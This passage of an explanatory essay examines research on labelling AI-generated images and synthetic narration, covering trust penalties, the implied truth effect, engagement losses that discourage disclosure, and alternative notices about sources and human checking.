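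The researchers had trouble finding real posts that used AI images to illustrate true claims, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Participants may have wondered why anyone would illustrate real news with AI images. Viewers can think of better reasons for a synthetic voice, such as translation or disability, so the penalty for labelling accurate narration could be smaller.

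Studies of AI labels on text have mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people rated labelled text as less accurate, but that labels had only limited wider effects. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy ratings. In a study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true or written by humans, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. The same assumption would hurt a historian who writes and checks her own script but uses a synthetic narrator. A label reading "synthetic voice, human-written script" might help her.

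The reason for using AI can also affect viewers' judgement. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites a study in which people responded better to an AI-generated news image when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. Even so, AI images reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs.

The penalty may also depend on what else people think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles. Attributing the profiles to AI lowered trust only when readers thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI writing. YouTube also mixes human and AI content, so viewers there may well trust a labelled narrator less.

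### Unlabelled content that gains credit

If some videos have a warning, viewers may assume the others are safe. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and first studied it with fact-checking labels on news headlines. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels by labelling only three of the six AI images that each participant saw. Seeing labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 1.9 points out of 100, about a fifth of the size of a label's direct effect. The increase was 2.4 points for genuine photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, and only the first was statistically significant. The labels may therefore have mostly raised belief in genuine photographs, but the study was too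 small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between the two increases.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found clearer evidence of harm. When AI images had labels, people were more likely to believe false claims illustrated by ordinary, human-made images. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines. The evidence for the effect is therefore reasonably good for images and weak for text. It remains untested for narrated videos, where labels on AI voices could likewise make people more likely to believe a false script read by a human actor.

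A rough calculation suggests how many labels a platform would need. Suppose that false AI images behave like the average image in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment:

- If the platform labels one in six, the labelled image loses 9.1 points and the other five gain 5 × 1.9 = 9.5, so total belief hardly changes.
- If it labels one in three, the labelled image loses 9.1 points and the other two gain 3.8, so total belief falls.

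LeeYouk cites an audit in which platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. At that rate, labels would probably do viewers' judgement of AI images more good than harm. This calculation leaves out false material made without AI, which would also seem more credible.

If the aim is to protect human work, labels succeed when they make people more likely to believe genuine photographs. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tended to credit unlabelled art they liked to humans, whoever or whatever had made it. Reliable labels could also help by correcting that, though the study didn't test whether people would then choose or pay for more human work. Wrong labels would have the opposite effect, as the Studio Resonate study showed with human voices.

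### Why honest producers bear the cost

Disclosure can also reduce engagement. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed TikTok data from after the platform introduced its disclosure rule and ran experiments. They found that engagement fell mainly because viewers felt less connected to the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. Showing more effort made the drop smaller. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* reports that TikTok videos with AI disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes.

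Gamage and colleagues found no change in engagement, but they used a survey that asked people what they would do with images. Behaviour on TikTok is probably a better guide to what creators can expect. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* also reports a drop in engagement, and warns that it may be larger for content that depends on authenticity or emotion.

YouTube doesn't penalize videos for disclosing AI use, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) notes that Spotify doesn't rank disclosed content lower either. The penalty therefore comes from viewers, and a producer can avoid it by not disclosing. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) warns that lower engagement could discourage disclosure.

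*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) treats disclosure as a choice that depends on how creators expect audiences and platforms to react. Suppose, for example, that a label would cost a producer 7% of a video's income, and that getting caught without one would cost all of it. The producer would then earn more on average by hiding the AI whenever the chance of getting caught is below 7%. A university or an established history channel would also risk its reputation, while a content farm that can open a new channel next week risks much less.

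If careful channels disclose synthetic narration more often than careless ones, viewers could mistake the label for a warning and avoid the more reliable channels. Suppose that 100 careful channels and 100 careless ones use synthetic narrators, and that 80 of the careful channels disclose this but only 20 of the careless ones do. Then 80% of the labelled channels would be careful, compared with 20% of the unlabelled ones.

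Self-declared labels therefore work best at deterring the producers who least need it. None of these studies measured whether disclosure rules reduced the number of unchecked videos.

### Notices about reliability

A notice could instead describe how the producer checked the video. It could apply to both human and synthetic narrators, and would give viewers something to investigate.

| Notice | What viewers can check | How it can fail |
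|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated voice" | where the voice came from, if a record or watermark survives | a false script read by an actor has no label |
| Named sources | whether the sources exist and support the claims | the references are invented or irrelevant |
| Responsible editor | who answers for mistakes | the editor is fictitious or checked nothing |
| Statement of what a person checked | whether those parts of the video are accurate | the statement is false or leaves out the riskiest claims |

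The most relevant test compared different disclosures about AI in news articles. According to LeeYouk, detailed notices about AI use, human oversight and accountability led more readers to check sources. They also reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants said they preferred detail. The extra checking is good for viewers, but losing subscribers gives publishers a reason to keep notices short.

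LeeYouk tested a more elaborate system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Creators could explain which parts of an image they had made with AI and why, and could attach their sources. Viewers could also see each creator's past disclosures. They used this information to judge trustworthiness, but approving of a disclosure didn't always lead them to trust the image, which makes sense because a creator can be open about using AI and still be wrong about the event. The study was too small to show whether the system improved accuracy.

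Some members of the public told Cristobal and colleagues that they wanted an expert, not just any person, to check AI-assisted science videos. Some also said that PaperTok's closing credits, which name the source paper, made a video more credible, but the researchers didn't compare the same video with and without credits. Higher trust alone would be a poor measure of success, because the false health videos that Jonathan Jarry investigated also had detailed references. A better test would show viewers videos with real and invented references and measure whether they noticed the difference.

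Positive labels might also reduce the unearned credibility that unlabelled videos gain. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment with news headlines in which adding "Verified" labels to true stories removed the implied truth effect, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval. Using such labels on YouTube would require someone to verify the videos and someone to pay for that work.

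A small producer could start with a narrower statement in the peasant video's description, naming a historian who had checked the dates and food prices, linking to her sources, and saying that nobody had checked the pictures. Viewers would then know which claims had expert support and where to send a correction. They might also trust the video less after learning that the pictures were unchecked, a loss that a producer who said nothing would avoid.
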